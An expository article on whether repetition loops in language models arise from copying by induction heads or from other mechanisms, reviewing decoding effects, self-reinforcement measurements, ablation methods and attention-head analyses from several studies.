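# Whether repetition loops in language models are copying by induction heads

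## Repetition loops, induction heads and the two explanations

A large language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it uses the whole context, meaning the prompt and everything it has written so far, to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Sometimes the model gets stuck in a repetition loop, writing the same sentence again and again until it reaches the length limit. There are two competing explanations for this. One is that a loop is misapplied copying by *induction heads*, components that continue a pattern found earlier in the context. The other is that repetition has its own dedicated components or is a diffuse effect of the whole network.

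Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, define a loop by its period. An output loops if there are a position T and a number n such that w(t + n) = w(t) for every t ≥ T, where w(t) is the token at position t. This means that from T on, the same n tokens repeat in the same order, whatever came before. One pass through them is a *cycle*, and n is the cycle length. In one of their examples, the small open model Pythia-1.4b received the line "Justice League Doom Movie 720p HD Free Download" and continued it with "Mortal Kombat: Legacy 720p HD Free Download", a blank line, the Mortal Kombat line again, and so on. The cycle is the Mortal Kombat line plus the blank line.

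No finite output can satisfy "for every t", so researchers set a threshold. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, a study of Google's Gemma 4 models, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) required the same block of 5 to 40 tokens to occur at least three times in a row at the end of the output. They also needed a second detector for lists that collapse into one repeated entry. When asked for the 88 constellations, Gemma 4 E2B got the first 47 entries mostly right and then filled entries 48 to 88 with "Volans". The entry numbers kept increasing, so this is not a loop under the strict definition. It is also hard to explain as verbatim copying, which would have repeated the number too.

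How often loops occur depends heavily on the model, the prompt and how tokens are chosen. Mahaut and Franzon gave Pythia-1.4b the first 50 characters of 16,000 ordinary sentences, always took the most probable next token, and got repetition in 82% of cases. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, sampled from newer models at default settings. Qwen3-4B looped in 0% of generations from prose prompts and 21% from prompts for structured output such as records and lists, while Llama-3.1-8B looped in 7% and 16%. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports degenerate text in 6.8% of generations overall, with 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), looping became less severe as models grew and instruction data improved, but became severe again in models that write out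 long chains of reasoning.

Part of this spread comes from decoding, the step that uses the model's scores to choose the next token. The model gives each possible next token a raw score, its *logit*. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results turns them into probabilities. *Greedy decoding* always takes the token with the highest probability, so the same context always yields the same continuation. If the context were limited to the last two tokens, greedy decoding would have to end in a loop, because there are finitely many pairs of tokens, so some pair must come up again, and everything after it would then repeat. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, studied this truncated process across 17 models. But in normal use the context grows with every token, so the tenth copy of a sentence follows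 nine earlier copies, while the second follows only one. Something in the network has to keep giving the same continuation the highest score even though the input has changed.

### The induction circuit

Nearly all the models in question are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a set of parts that pass information to one another by adding to shared vectors. Each token position has one such vector, the *residual stream*, and every layer reads from it and adds its result to it. Attention layers consist of many *attention heads*, which move information between positions. For each position, a head distributes its attention over that position and the earlier ones, and retrieves a transformed version of the information there. Where a head attends and what it retrieves are separable computations. Feed-forward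 layers, also called MLP layers, work within a single position. Each of their neurons becomes active on some pattern in the vector and adds a fixed direction to it, in proportion to the neuron's activity. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits.

An induction head depends on another attention head. Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", with each word treated as one token, the model has to predict what follows the second "cat".

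1. In an early layer, a *previous-token head* attends from each position to the one just before it and copies information across. At "sat", it adds to the residual stream a record that the preceding token was "cat".
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second "cat", with these records at all earlier positions. The record at "sat" matches, so the head attends to "sat".
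3. The head copies the identity of the attended token to the current position, and the logit of "sat" rises.

If the model now outputs "sat", the same steps favour "on", then "the", "mat" and the full stop. Nothing in the mechanism marks the end of a copy, so the steps continue past the full stop. The earlier full stop was followed by "The" and then "cat", so the steps favour those words next, which brings the circuit back to where it started.

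With a lower-case "the" in both places, a match on that one token would point to both "cat" and "mat". But Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, often observed heads that match loosely over several preceding tokens, and others that match tokens with similar meanings, such as a word and its translation. They also saw evidence that GPT-2 can produce the same behaviour using position information, without a previous-token head. The two-step circuit is still the standard case. Models with a single attention layer do not develop induction heads because they cannot complete the first step, so the position of "sat" contains no information about the "cat" before it. When Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each position could blend in information from the position before it, even one-layer models showed the jump in learning from context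 that normally accompanies induction heads.

To find these heads in a large model, Olsson and colleagues drew 25 random tokens, so that knowledge of English wouldn't help, and showed the model the sequence four times in a row. They recorded where each head attended. The *prefix-matching score* is the average attention that a head pays, from each token in the later copies, to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. With two copies, for example, a head that always attends from the second "cat" to the first "sat", and does the same for every other token, scores close to 1. A separate *copying score*, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how far the head raises the logit of the token it attends to, relative to other tokens. They define an induction head as one that does both prefix matching and copying.

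A head can score high on prefix matching but low on copying. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues describe a head that copies text literally, with a prefix-matching score of 0.75 and a copying score of 0.89, and a head involved in translation, with scores of 0.85 and 0.20. Some larger models also contained a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores, which means they find the earlier match but make its continuation less likely. Later work often omits the copying score. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) justifies this by arguing that copying ability seems to be distributed over nearly all heads, so prefix matching picks out induction heads more cleanly. Prefix matching alone may be a good way to find the heads that detect repetition, but it is riskier in a study of what causes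 repetition, because heads chosen only by their attention can include some that suppress it.

### Why copying would overshoot

Language models are trained to predict the next token of existing text. In such text, a phrase that has already occurred, such as a name, refrain, table row or legal formula, is more likely than other phrases to occur again. Copying therefore lowers the average prediction error, though it makes some predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after the short period of training in which induction heads form. The model got better at finishing "The Dursleys", which appears several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

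The copying explanation holds that loops are this error on a larger scale, and that the copying rule is *overgeneralized*. In a document that a person wrote, three identical sentences in a row are good evidence that a fourth is coming, since the writer presumably had a reason for repeating them. During generation, the model wrote the three sentences itself, so they are evidence only of its own earlier choices, but the induction circuit works on them in the same way. Each new copy adds another match to the context, and the probability of the sentence tends to rise with each repetition, an effect called *self-reinforcement*. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) present the strongest form of the copying view in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*.

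### The rival explanation

The alternative to the induction-head explanation has two versions, which otherwise have little in common. In the first, repetition has or involves separate components. *Repetition Neurons* (2024), by Tatsuya Hiraoka and Kentaro Inui, identifies feed-forward neurons that are more active once repetition has begun. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) identifies features, or directions in the model's activity, that produce repetition when researchers strengthen them. On this version, a model could loop because such a neuron or feature is active, whatever the induction heads are doing.

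The other explanation involves no fixed circuit. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes 2024 work by Maor Ivgi and colleagues in which a model falls back on repeating earlier text when it finds no plausible continuation. Mahaut and Franzon add that in loops arising from ordinary text, many heads each contribute a little. These two ideas are compatible, but neither implies the other. The fallback idea is about when repetition happens, and induction heads could still carry it out. Only the claim that the effect is spread over the network conflicts with the copying view.

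The explanations can also be combined. Zhang and colleagues surveyed the work up to early 2026 and concluded that loops probably come from heads, neurons and features acting together, with neurons in later layers amplifying a copying signal that induction heads pass on. If so, the two explanations partly describe successive stages of the same process. Disabling the heads should then make the neurons less active too, whereas neurons that detect repetition in some other way should stay active. If the effect is spread across many components, removing any small set of them should do little to reduce looping.

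Other work argues that models repeat because their training text does. Vera Zúñiga points out that nobody has yet used a broad set of independently trained models to decide between this explanation and those based on the trained network. The two can both be true, because data affects a model's output through what the model learned from it. Earlier studies that Vera Zúñiga cites found that repetition in the data affects whether induction heads form and how well they work.

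### Starting, continuing and failing to leave

"What causes the loop?" runs together at least three questions, and the evidence may answer them differently.

The copying view has the most difficulty explaining how a loop starts, because an induction head can only continue something that is already in the context. In the Mortal Kombat example, "720p HD Free Download" was in the prompt, so a head could have copied it. "Mortal Kombat: Legacy" was not, so its first appearance needs another explanation. Copying could explain its second appearance, because "Mortal" had already followed a blank line once, and a match on that blank line would be enough to favour "Mortal" again. Only an experiment could settle whether induction heads did this, but the example shows that copying would need very little shared text.

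A loop *keeps going* because something gives the next token of the cycle a high logit in every repetition. The copying view is most natural as an explanation of this.

Why the model *stays* in a loop depends on the decoding method as well as on the network. Chen and Wang worked out the exact conditions. Under greedy decoding, a position in the cycle is locked when the token that continues the loop is more probable than any other. A margin of 40% to 39% is enough, and the loop never ends if every position stays locked. Sampling from the full distribution never locks a position, because every other token keeps some chance of being drawn. If each token of a 20-token cycle has probability 0.99, the chance of completing one more cycle is 0.99 to the power 20, about 82%, and the chance of completing ten more is about 13%. Top-p sampling, a common setting, keeps only the most probable tokens that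 together reach a threshold, say 0.9, and discards the rest. In this example the loop token reaches 0.9 by itself, so every other token is discarded and the model cannot leave the loop. Chen and Wang gave eleven open models text repeated up to 200 times. With top-p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the repeated passages, depending on the model, were locked throughout the last ten repetitions, while none were locked with unrestricted sampling. So a model may fail to leave a loop partly because of a setting outside the network, which no study of its heads or neurons would reveal.

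### Natural, induced and requested repetition

Experiments also differ in how the repetition starts. A *natural loop* starts on its own after ordinary text, while an *induced loop* starts from a prompt that already contains the repeated sequence at least twice. For instance, *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) uses an input that repeats "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place" many times, and tracks how quickly the probability of each word approaches 1. *Requested repetition* is output that follows an instruction to repeat something, such as to write one word fifty times.

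Most of the mechanistic evidence involves induced loops, which are convenient but close to the test that defines an induction head. The prefix-matching score is computed on repeated sequences, so high-scoring heads should be active when the prompt is a repeated sequence. Their activity there is weak evidence about natural loops. Mahaut and Franzon addressed this by making matched pairs. They let the model fall into a natural loop, took the sequence it repeated, and presented that sequence twice as a new prompt. Both prompts lead to the same output, so any internal difference must come from how the model got there. The distinction between natural and induced loops becomes less clear over time, because after a couple of cycles the context of a natural loop is also full of copies.

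Models can also have the opposite problem and fail to keep repeating when asked to. The models studied in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) often failed to repeat a single word accurately when instructed to, and drifted into unrelated text. The paper traces this failure to *attention sinks*, the tendency of many heads to give the first token of the context a very large share of attention. This difference is a good reason to check results about repetition loops before applying them to requested repetition, or the reverse.

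### Ablation and activation patching

A head can be active during a loop without the loop depending on it. Researchers test for dependence by *ablation*, which means disabling a component and comparing the model's behaviour with and without it. The simplest method sets the component's output to zero. But later layers may never normally receive a zero, so any damage could come more from the unusual input than from the loss of the component. A gentler method therefore sets the output to its average over many texts.

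The way an ablation is done can change its result. In most of their ablations, Olsson and colleagues recorded where every head attends in a normal run, then removed one head while holding all attention patterns fixed. This isolates what the head contributes to the output. But a previous-token head matters to the induction circuit because it changes where the induction head attends, and an ablation that freezes attention would miss that effect. Also, if two heads do the same job, removing only one may change little, so both can look unimportant.

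*Activation patching* replaces a component's activity in one run with its activity from another. For example, an experimenter runs the model on "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", and again with the first "cat" changed to "cow", so that the second "cat" has no earlier match. The experimenter then inserts the induction head's output at the last position of the original run into the altered run. If the logit of "sat" rises, that output is sufficient to produce some of the effect. Inserting the altered run's output into the original run tests whether the original prediction depended on the head's output. Elhage and colleagues used the same basic method, substituting saved activity from an earlier run, to measure how much combinations of heads contribute. Patching usually disturbs the model less than setting the activity to zero, because the inserted activity comes from a real run on nearly the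 same text.

The choice of measure can also mislead in studies of loops. An ablation that lowers the loop token's probability from 0.99 to 0.70 doesn't change the output under greedy decoding, because the token remains the most likely one. Lazaridis and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in Gemma 4 E2B. They took a recorded loop, zeroed the attention or feed-forward output of each layer in turn, and found the largest effect on the loop token's probability in layers 13 to 15. But the edit that best prevented loops in full generations acted earlier, on one neuron in layer 10 and another in layer 12. When they repeated the layer ablation on six further recorded loops per model, the layer with the strongest effect never matched the one they had originally selected.

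## Why copying would sustain a loop, and why loops can occur without it

A greedy decoder can loop without copying anything. One example is a toy model with a four-word vocabulary that predicts the next word from the current word alone. Each row of the table gives the model's probabilities for the next word.

| Current word | the | dog | cat | saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
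| dog | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| cat | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| saw | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

After "cat", greedy decoding picks "saw", "the" and "dog", then repeats those three words forever. The model keeps no record of what it has already written. If it sampled from the table instead, the chance of completing another pass would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28, however many passes it had already completed.

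A model that reads the last W tokens, from a vocabulary of V tokens, has at most V^W possible full windows, so greedy decoding must end in a cycle, just as it must with a two-token window. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (Pakniyat, 2026) proves this. Some context must recur within as many steps as there are possible contexts, and the cycle can't be longer than that. The proof assumes that generation never stops, so a model can avoid the loop by producing an end-of-text token.

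This guarantee is very weak for real models. GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens and a window of 1,024, so it has about 10^4814 possible full windows. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) counts about 10^9632 possible transitions between contexts for GPT-3. Most of these contexts are gibberish, and *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of plausible ones as V × b^(W−1), where V is the vocabulary size, W is the window length and b is the number of tokens that could sensibly come next. Even with b = 10, GPT-2 small would have about 10^1028 plausible contexts.

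The finite-state argument also doesn't apply until the context window is full, because a context that is still growing can't recur. Pakniyat calls looping under greedy decoding a direct consequence of having finitely many states, which is true in the limit but doesn't explain the loops people see in practice. The Pythia-1.4b loops that Mahaut and Franzon recorded all began within 300 generated tokens, when the window still had plenty of room.

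Results from very short windows don't carry over well to longer ones either. In Vera Zúñiga's cross-model census, eight of 17 models tended to end up repeating one token endlessly when they could read only two tokens. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) then widened the window for six models. With a two-token window, between 22% and 70% of random starts ended in a single repeating token. With a 16-token window, none did in four of the six models. Those four models must still cycle eventually, but through more than one token.

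### High-inflow words

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, built a theory of repetition on models like the toy one, where the next word depends only on the current word. Let B be the table of transition probabilities, leaving out the end-of-sentence symbol. The diagonal entries of B^k are the probabilities that each word comes back after k steps. A loop has to go round twice to count as repetition, so their measure, the *average repetition probability*, uses 2k steps:

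R = Σ tr(B^(2k)) / (ζn)^k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, n is the vocabulary size and ζ is the share of table entries above zero, so ζn is the average number of words that can follow a given word. Greedy decoding leaves one successor per word, so ζn = 1 and the later terms do not shrink. In the toy model, every third term equals 3, so the sum is infinite. Sampling allows more successors, which lowers Fu and colleagues' upper bound on R.

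Another of their bounds gets looser when some word has a high *inflow*, which is the sum of the probabilities of reaching it from every other word. In the toy table the inflow of "saw" is 1.4 and that of "cat" is 0.6. If many words lead to the same word, the text can easily return to it. Fu and colleagues conclude that language itself causes repetition, through high-inflow pairs such as "involved in". To test this, they merged such pairs into single tokens and trained a language model on the result. Repeated fragments made up 92% of the generated text with greedy decoding, 41% with sampling at a reduced temperature, and 29% with reduced-temperature sampling and merged pairs. In translation, where the source sentence constrains the output, the share was only 5% even with greedy decoding.

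Inflow has been a worse predictor of where loops end up. Vera Zúñiga checked the most common endpoint in each of 13 models that read two tokens at a time. Twelve of the endpoints were in the top tenth for inflow, but common words tend to have high inflow. Compared with 50 tokens of similar frequency, the endpoint stood out in only one model. Li and colleagues (2023) had already traced the benefit of merging pairs to repetition in the training data.

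The bigger problem is extending the result from the toy model to a real one. Fu and colleagues assume that context changes the table at each step only by small, independent, random amounts that average zero and have a variance below 1/n, which means a standard deviation below 0.01 for a vocabulary of 10,000. Under these assumptions, their theorem shows that R probably stays close to its value in the toy model. But if each copy of a sentence makes the next copy more likely, the changes are neither independent nor zero on average, and the theorem doesn't cover them.

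### What a copying boost changes

Suppose that after token A a model gives B a probability of 0.20 and C 0.30, while all other tokens share the remaining 0.50 and none of them exceeds 0.30. B followed A earlier in the context, so an induction head adds an amount β to B's logit. This multiplies B's weight by e^β before the model rescales the probabilities to sum to 1:

p(B) = 0.20e^β / (0.20e^β + 0.80)

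| Boost to B's logit | Probability of B | Probability of C | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | C |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.27 | B |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.22 | B |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.13 | B |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.06 | B |

The greedy choice switches from C to B at a boost of ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, and a larger boost doesn't change the output. A natural loop under greedy decoding may need an even smaller boost, because each token of the first copy was already the most probable one when the model chose it. Copying may only have to keep it the most probable as the context changes.

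Under sampling, a larger boost to the repeated tokens' probabilities makes the loop last longer, even when those probabilities are already near 1. If each token in a ten-token cycle has a probability of 0.95, the chance of completing another pass is 0.60, and the expected number of further complete passes is about 1.5. At 0.99 per token, the chance is 0.90 and the expected number is about 9.5. At 0.999, the chance is 0.99 and the expected number is about 99. The rise from 0.95 to 0.999 would be barely visible on a graph of token probabilities, but it increases the expected number of further passes more than 60-fold.

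It isn't obvious that more copies should mean a bigger boost, because a head's attention weights always sum to 1. A simplified calculation shows how it could happen. Say the context opens with 100 ordinary tokens, the cycle has ten tokens, and the head gives a matching position 150 times the weight of any other. After n full copies there are n matching positions and 100 + 9n others, so the matches receive 150n / (159n + 100) of the attention. This is 58% after one copy, 72% after two and 84% after five, and it can never exceed 94%. If the boost is proportional to this share, it climbs quickly and then levels off. (Wang and colleagues express the stronger idea, that induction heads come to dominate the output, in a set of lemmas.)

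### Measurements of self-reinforcement

The measured curves have this shape. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a 16-layer transformer with 750 million parameters on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They repeated 1,000 sentences from Wikitext-103, 1,000 from a corpus of books and 1,000 strings of random words 100 times each. They then compared each token's probability in every copy with its probability in the first.

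After only one earlier copy of a sentence, more than 90% of the tokens became more probable. The average probability then rose with further copies until it reached a ceiling. Sentences that were more probable at the start rose faster and ended higher, which makes greedy decoding prone to loops, since it tends to write probable sentences. These loops were all induced, but Xu and colleagues also followed a natural one, in which the model kept writing that a lunar crater "is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands". The probability of "located" rose in the same way.

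Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, found the effect in seven OPT models (125 million to 30 billion parameters) and four LLaMA models (7 to 65 billion). When they repeated "Answer is A" to LLaMA-7B, the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Even strings of random tokens reached probabilities near 1, although the effect on such strings had been weaker in Xu and colleagues' smaller model. Changes this large, and always in the same direction, are far outside what Fu and colleagues' theorem allows.

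Yan and colleagues then looked for the smallest unit that reinforces itself. They kept two tokens of a random sentence fixed and replaced all the others with new random tokens in each copy. The probability of the second fixed token rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several copies when the two were adjacent, and to about 0.2 when other tokens separated them, whatever the distance.

Models appear to learn this from ordinary text. In 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, Yan and colleagues found that the more often a word had already occurred in a passage, the more likely it was to occur again. They also trained three small models to continue passages. The first received intact passages, the second received passages with the words that would recur later hidden, and the third received passages with the same number of random words hidden. Hiding the recurring words hurt prediction most.

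Training can also reverse the effect. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on artificially repeated sentences, with a loss that pulled the probability of each token towards half its value in the previous copy. Probabilities then fell as a sentence was repeated, and the share of duplicate sentences in greedy output dropped from 14.5% to 2.9%, while the model predicted ordinary text slightly better. But 22% of four-word sequences in the output were still duplicates, compared with 1.1% in human text, so a model can evidently repeat itself often even when repeating a whole sentence doesn't make it more probable.

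### Whether rising probability points to induction heads

Rising probability shows that something in the model is using the repeated text, but it doesn't identify the mechanism. Even an ideal predictor with no attention heads would produce such a curve. Suppose that in one document in 1,000, each sentence has a 99% chance of repeating the last, and that in all other documents the chance is 0.02%, the rate Xu and colleagues report for Wikitext-103. At the start, the predictor should assign a repeat a probability of about 0.1%. After one repeat, the probability of another should rise to 82%, and after two, to 99%. Induction heads could implement this calculation, but so could feed-forward neurons that respond to repetition, or many small contributions from across the network.

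Yan and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly in one experiment. They repeated the test with adjacent tokens in LLaMA-65B while preventing every token from attending to the one just before it, and reinforcement became about ten times weaker. This fits the induction circuit well, because its first step uses a previous-token head. But if the block applies in every layer, no information about the preceding token can reach a position by any route. That would disable any mechanism that depends on the order of adjacent tokens, including a neuron that detects repeated pairs. The model was also never trained with such a block, so part of the drop may come from general damage to the model.

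The result for separated tokens is harder to explain with the standard circuit. Suppose the fixed tokens are X and Y, with a new random token between them in each copy. When the model predicts Y, the current token is the random one, which has usually not occurred before. A head that matches only the current token then has nothing to copy, yet Y still becomes more probable. Heads that match loosely over several tokens could explain this, and so could a general tendency to favour words that have already occurred. In exact loops the tokens are adjacent, so the standard circuit can copy them, but it is probably not the only source of the rise in probability.

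Natural and induced loops also differ at the start. In Mahaut and Franzon's matched pairs, the model gave the repeated tokens high probabilities from the beginning of the natural loops, but in the induced loops they began much lower and rose steeply. Copying explains the steep rise more easily than the high starting point.

### What each explanation predicts

Since output probabilities can't separate the explanations, the evidence has to come from inside the model or from changes to its training.

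| Evidence | Copying by induction heads | Separate neurons or features | Effect spread over the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention during natural loops | From the second pass on, heads with high prefix-matching scores attend to the earlier continuation and raise its logit | These heads may be active, but most of the rise in the logit comes from elsewhere | Many heads each contribute a little |
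| Ablation | Disabling induction heads prevents more loops than disabling the same number of other heads | Disabling the neurons or features prevents loops while induction heads still copy normally | No small group of components makes much difference |
| Training | Self-reinforcement appears when induction heads form, and stays weak in models that can't form them | Self-reinforcement appears with the neurons or features, perhaps at a different time | Repetition changes gradually as the model improves |

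The ablation row needs a control for general damage. Disabling any important component worsens a model's predictions, which might make it loop more or less for reasons unrelated to copying. A fair comparison would disable other heads whose removal worsens predictions of ordinary text by a similar amount, both before the loop begins and after it is established.

The prediction in the training row is about self-reinforcement because loops alone are weak evidence of copying. A model that has learned only which word tends to follow which will loop under greedy decoding, as the toy model does, well before it has any induction heads. Finding loops early in training, or in a model with one attention layer, would therefore not count against copying as the explanation of later loops. Measuring how the probabilities change from one copy to the next is more informative. They stay flat in a loop like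 the toy model's. If they rise in a model without induction heads, some other mechanism is using the repeated text.

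## Attention patterns and head contributions during loops

While a model loops, researchers can separately measure where each attention head attends and how the head's output changes the logits. At every position, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream, called the *query*, the *key* and the *value*. The better an earlier position's key matches the current query, the more attention that position receives. The head retrieves the value from that position, weighted by the attention, so an attention pattern shows how heavily each value counts but not how it changes the logits.

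Most observations of looping models are of attention patterns. Mahaut and Franzon also measured contributions to the logits and found that natural and induced loops differ.

### Telling prefix matching from attention to recent text

Once a loop has run for a while, most of the nearby text is repeated, so nearly every head attends to repeated text whatever its function. Which of the repeated tokens a head attends to is more informative. The table shows the position that each of four kinds of head attends to during the second pass of "red green blue red green blue", with positions numbered 1 to 6.

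| Kind of head | At 4 ("red") | At 5 ("green") | At 6 ("blue") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | 2 ("green") | 3 ("blue") | 4 ("red") |
| Same-token head | 1 ("red") | 2 ("green") | 3 ("blue") |
| Previous-token head | 3 ("blue") | 4 ("red") | 5 ("green") |
| Fixed-position head | 1 ("red") | 1 ("red") | 1 ("red") |

Only the induction head attends at every step to the word that comes next in the loop. Same-token heads, which are common in early layers according to *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), respond just as reliably to repetition.

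Researchers often plot attention as a map with one row for each current position and one column for each attended position. Induction, same-token and previous-token heads produce diagonal lines on this map, because the attended position moves forward with the current one. A fixed-position head produces a vertical line. The diagonals have different offsets. If the cycle has n tokens, an induction head attends n − 1 positions back (or 2n − 1, 3n − 1 and so on), a same-token head attends n positions back, and a previous-token head attends one position back.

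A single loop can't always distinguish an induction head from a head that attends to a fixed position or to recent tokens. In a three-word cycle, a head that always attends two positions back looks like an induction head, and only a loop with a different cycle length would distinguish them. In a loop of one repeated token, the previous token, the matching token and the next token are all the same word. Coarse measures, such as the share of attention on the last 128 tokens, have a similar problem. The cycles that Mahaut and Franzon recorded averaged about 25 tokens, so the last 128 tokens of such a loop contain five copies. A head that does prefix matching and a head that attends to anything recent could give them the same share of attention.

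Scrambling one copy of a repeated phrase tests whether a head relies on matching, because it disrupts the match but keeps the same words. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, ran this test on Qwen2.5-1.5B. They repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times and examined a group of induction heads in layer 15. When they scrambled the word order of the third copy, two of the heads, numbers 4 and 7, almost stopped attending to it. These two heads must use word order, as prefix matching requires, because a preference for familiar words or for a region of the text wouldn't produce this change.

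With all seven copies intact, the heads still behaved differently. Head 1 attended mostly to the latest copy, head 6 attended more to the first than to the others, and head 4 attended about equally to all of them. Head 7 also attended to all the copies, but its attention fell on tokens around the earlier match as well as on the token that followed it.

A head like number 4 can contribute to self-reinforcement because its boost to the loop token can grow as copies accumulate. A head like number 1 needs only one earlier copy, and a tenth adds little to its effect. Head 1 is also the easiest to mistake for a head that simply attends to recent text, because the latest copy is always close by during a loop.

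Saanum and Schulz then mixed three scrambled versions of the phrase, with three copies of each in random order. Head 7 at first attended to all the earlier text, and later mainly to copies of the current version. They suggest that the head learns during the prompt, perhaps from a prediction-error signal. A simpler possibility is that it matches on several preceding words, and that early in the prompt there is often no earlier copy of the right version to match. Either way, an induction head can pick out one of several earlier continuations of the same word, as it would need to in a long cycle where words such as "the" recur. These repetitions were all induced, though, so they don't show what the heads do in a natural loop.

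### Head contributions in natural and induced loops

Mahaut and Franzon took their 16,000 opening fragments from the Pile, the Pythia models' training data. They ran their main experiments on Pythia-1.4b and repeated them on Pythia-70m and Pythia-6.9b with 1,000 fragments each. The matched induced prompts led all three models to repeat every time. The ordinary fragments led to repetition in 98.9% of cases for Pythia-70m, 82.5% for Pythia-1.4b and 83.1% for Pythia-6.9b. Mahaut and Franzon read this as support for earlier findings that smaller models repeat more, but only the smallest model clearly differs from the others. With 1,000 fragments, the 0.6-point gap between the two larger models is within sampling error.

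For each head, they computed a contrast, which is the amount the head adds to the logit of the token that continues the loop minus the amount it adds to the logit of a competing token that would leave the loop. A head that adds 1.2 to the first and 0.5 to the second has a contrast of +0.7. Researchers can calculate these amounts because each head adds its output to the residual stream, so they can convert that output into logits separately. Like the copying score, and unlike an attention weight, the contrast can be negative, so it distinguishes heads that copy the loop token from heads that suppress it.

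In Pythia-1.4b, two heads supported the cycle in both natural and induced loops, while other heads contributed in only one of the two conditions. The two shared heads' contribution peaked at the second cycle, which fits induction heads well because that is the first cycle with an earlier copy to match. This doesn't prove that they are induction heads, since the contrast measures what a head adds and not where it attends.

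The two kinds of loop otherwise differed. In natural loops, many heads across the network supported the repeated tokens, already in the early cycles. In induced loops, only a few heads did, while several others counteracted the repetition, more strongly as generation went on. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that these negative heads might suppress competing procedures or continuations, but they don't settle the question. One possibility is copy suppression, in which a head finds a repeated token and lowers its score.

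Although the outputs are matched, part of the difference between the conditions may come from context missing from the induced prompt. That prompt omits the text that made the sequence likely in the first place, so the model has less to go on and relies more on copying. In the first cycle of a natural loop, there is no earlier cycle for an induction head to copy, and one would expect many heads to support any confidently predicted piece of ordinary text, whether or not it later turns into a loop. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears for copying in induced loops and a diffuse effect in natural ones. A prompt that kept the original text and added two copies of the sequence after it would help to separate the effect of copying from that of the missing context.

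The later cycles are better evidence of what keeps a loop going, and in them the conditions become more alike. Head activity in the natural loops levels off or falls, and the model's certainty reaches a similarly high level in both conditions. Mahaut and Franzon think natural loops may shift towards a strategy based on nearby text. If they are right, a natural loop could begin without copying and come to depend on it after a few cycles.

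Averages over a whole cycle can also hide the most important step, the return from the end of the cycle to its beginning. In a cycle of 25 tokens, the return is only one token, or 4% of the average. Most of the other transitions would be easy to predict even in text that didn't loop. For example, "Download" is a likely word after "720p HD Free". Many heads could support the other 24 tokens while a few induction heads supply the return, or the opposite could be true. Analyzing the return token alone would test the copying explanation better than analyzing the cycle as a whole.

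### Certainty, sampling and model size

The probabilities of the repeated tokens start high in natural loops and low in induced ones. They climb most steeply in the induced loops, around the second cycle. Mahaut and Franzon also measured entropy, which is high when many tokens have similar probabilities and zero when one token has all the probability. Entropy falls as the loop continues, and it falls faster in the larger models.

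Under top-p sampling, when the prompt contained few cycles and p was below 0.5, almost every output still looped, but often with different words from the loop that greedy decoding had produced. Mahaut and Franzon measured the overlap between the two sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell below 0.5 for both induced and natural loops, and below 0.25 for natural loops. When they added more cycles to the prompt, the induced loops stayed close to the greedy sequence even at high values of p, while the natural loops continued to vary.

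In the Mortal Kombat example, the model repeated the line exactly at p = 0.2, 0.6 and 1 when the prompt contained copies of it. But when given the original prompt about a Justice League film, it wrote about a superhero film with a female lead at p = 0.6, and about "Sonic Boom" in 3D at p = 1.

Simple copying does not easily explain why the repeated content changes. If several copies of a sentence are already in the context, an induction circuit should favour that sentence, not repetition in general. Mahaut and Franzon conclude that the natural case draws on broader contextual information, which supports repetition while allowing the words to change. Copying could still explain part of the behaviour. Other continuations are also plausible given the original context, so sampling may occasionally lead the model out of the first loop, and whatever it writes next can then be repeated in a new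 one. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how much ordinary text the model wrote between loops.

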